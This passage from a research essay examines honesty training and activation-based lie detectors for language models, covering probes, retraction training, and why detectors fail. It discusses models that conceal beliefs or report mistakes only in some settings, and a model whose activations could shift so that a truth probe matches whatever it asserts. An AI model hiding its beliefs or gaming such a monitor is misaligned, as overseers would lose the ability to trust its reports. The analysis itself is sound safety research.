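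Yang and Jia then used LoRA to train models to follow each answer with "is the correct answer" or "is not the correct answer". The share of errors that Llama 3.1 8B retracted rose from 26 to 85 per cent on the birthplace questions, and from 15 to 90 per cent on questions about celebrities' parents. On the birthplace questions it also retracted more correct answers, and the share of its retractions that were justified fell from 90 to 78 per cent.

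The training could have taught the model to report doubts it already had, or it could have changed how the model represents its errors. After training, the original probes separated right answers from wrong ones better, without refitting, and the original steering directions still controlled retraction. Yang and Jia conclude that the training made the model's internal beliefs more accurate and reused the existing link between belief and retraction.

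If so, honesty training changed what the model represents in this case. But the probe reads the last token of the answer, where the fine-tuned model also prepares to write "is" or "is not the correct answer". The activations there could instead have changed because the model was about to produce a verdict. Testing the probe on the same claims in a different setting, such as a statement from a user, would help distinguish the two explanations.

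### What a lie detector needs

A lie detector that works from a model's activations looks for a conflict between what the model asserts and what it represents as true. It can succeed only if the contrary belief survives training. The quirky models are favourable cases because their training required them to keep the truth available. But in most of the models trained on an immersive story, the probe now ranks the false claim above the true one, so a detector based on that probe would classify the claim as honest.

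The claim would still be false, but because training changed the belief along with the assertion, it would be an error rather than a lie, and finding an error requires checking the claim against outside evidence. Developers therefore face a tradeoff, because a false fact that the model fully absorbs seems to cause less misalignment but leaves less for a detector to find. This tradeoff doesn't arise when the new fact is true, since a developer who updates a model with last month's election result wants to replace the old belief. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues recommend testing both whether a model believes such an update and whether it can repeat it.

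Many cases are less clear-cut. Role-play training can shift a model's representation of a claim only part of the way. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* describes this as neither straightforwardly honest nor deceptive. A detector can also miss a belief that survives training, as Cooney and colleagues showed with models whose written reasoning stated the belief they were hiding.

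Training a language model to detect lies hasn't solved the problem either. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned detectors on lies from open-source models. On new kinds of lies, these detectors barely did better than the same sort of model with a suitable prompt, and larger models with only a prompt often did better than the detectors.

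Honesty training may similarly teach a way of reporting that applies only in some settings. A quirky model gives true answers when the prompt names Alice and wrong answers when it names Bob, using much the same internal information. Another model could learn to report its mistakes in prompts that resemble its honesty training and still conceal them elsewhere. Asking the model about itself is not a dependable check. Cooney and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B, which researchers have used to build many of the models trained to lie, reports unreliably on its own goals and behaviour.

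A developer could instead reward the model whenever a truth probe's output matches what the model asserts. The model could earn that reward by asserting what it believes, or its activations could change until the probe's output matches whatever it asserts. Sutradhar and Roger ran into a version of this problem when they rewarded a model for acting on a false fact without citing its source. To tell which had happened, the developer would need a test of belief that was not used in training.
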